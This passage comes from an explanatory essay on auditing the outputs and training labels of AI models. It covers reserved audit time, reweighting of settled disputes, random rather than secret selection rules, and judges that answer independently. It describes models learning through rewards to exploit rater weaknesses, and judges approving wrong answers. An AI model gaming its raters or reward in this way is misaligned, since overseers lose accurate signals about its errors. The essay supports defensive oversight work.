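Audits of agreed outputs need reserved time, or a rise in disputes will leave no time for them. If reviewers can check 200 outputs a day, reserving 50 of those checks for audits would cover 2% of 2,500 agreed outputs. The chance of review for each of 600 disputes would fall from one in three to one in four.

Reserving time for different kinds of dispute also helps. If 500 disputes are about tone and 100 are about facts, reserving 100 reviews for the factual disputes ensures that those about tone can't delay them. Reviewers must also have the right expertise, because a lawyer with time to spare can't necessarily settle a dispute about chemistry. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) includes this limit by restricting which targets each inspector can audit.

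A developer deciding whether to release an output or a model can hold back disputed cases until someone settles them. In training, however, treating every unsettled dispute as a failure would penalise correct answers, as the worked example shows. If reviewers can settle only a random third of the disputes, the developer can leave out the rest and give each settled one three times the weight, as in the earlier estimates of overall error, although this makes the training signal noisier.

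Keeping the selection rule secret gives limited protection, because rewards alone can adapt a model to a rule it has never seen described. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) design audits to work even if the other party knows the selection probabilities, because nobody can predict the random draw. A developer can still vary the topics and raters so that exploiting any single weakness isn't rewarded every time.

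Das and colleagues found no advantage in adjusting audit rates to the reports received. But they assumed that no single agent could affect the overall pattern, whereas one AI model may produce every output. A developer who discovers a new fault should probably audit similar outputs more often.

Some labels should stay out of training. Zhou could measure the gap between acceptance and accuracy because the exact-match check was never part of the reward. If a developer uses audit results as penalties, it needs a separate random sample to check whether the penalties worked.

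### Fresh raters and independent answers

Raters and judges not used in training can catch errors that the original ones now miss. However, the people in the study by Wen and colleagues and the Llama judge in Zhou's study were new to the outputs and still approved many wrong answers. Changing how raters and judges assess an answer may be more useful. When Zhou made a judge commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was just told to recompute them. Taking the training reward from a judge that answered independently also prevented the rise in accepted errors.

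That method works for maths problems, where a judge can solve the problem and compare two short answers. Human raters could do the same with many factual questions by looking up the answer before reading the model's. It would be harder with a long essay, because many different answers would be acceptable.

Regularly replacing all the raters would also waste experience, because raters can improve with practice, as those in the DeepMind study did. A developer could instead keep the experienced raters and send a random sample of their items to new raters, to check whether both groups still catch the same errors.
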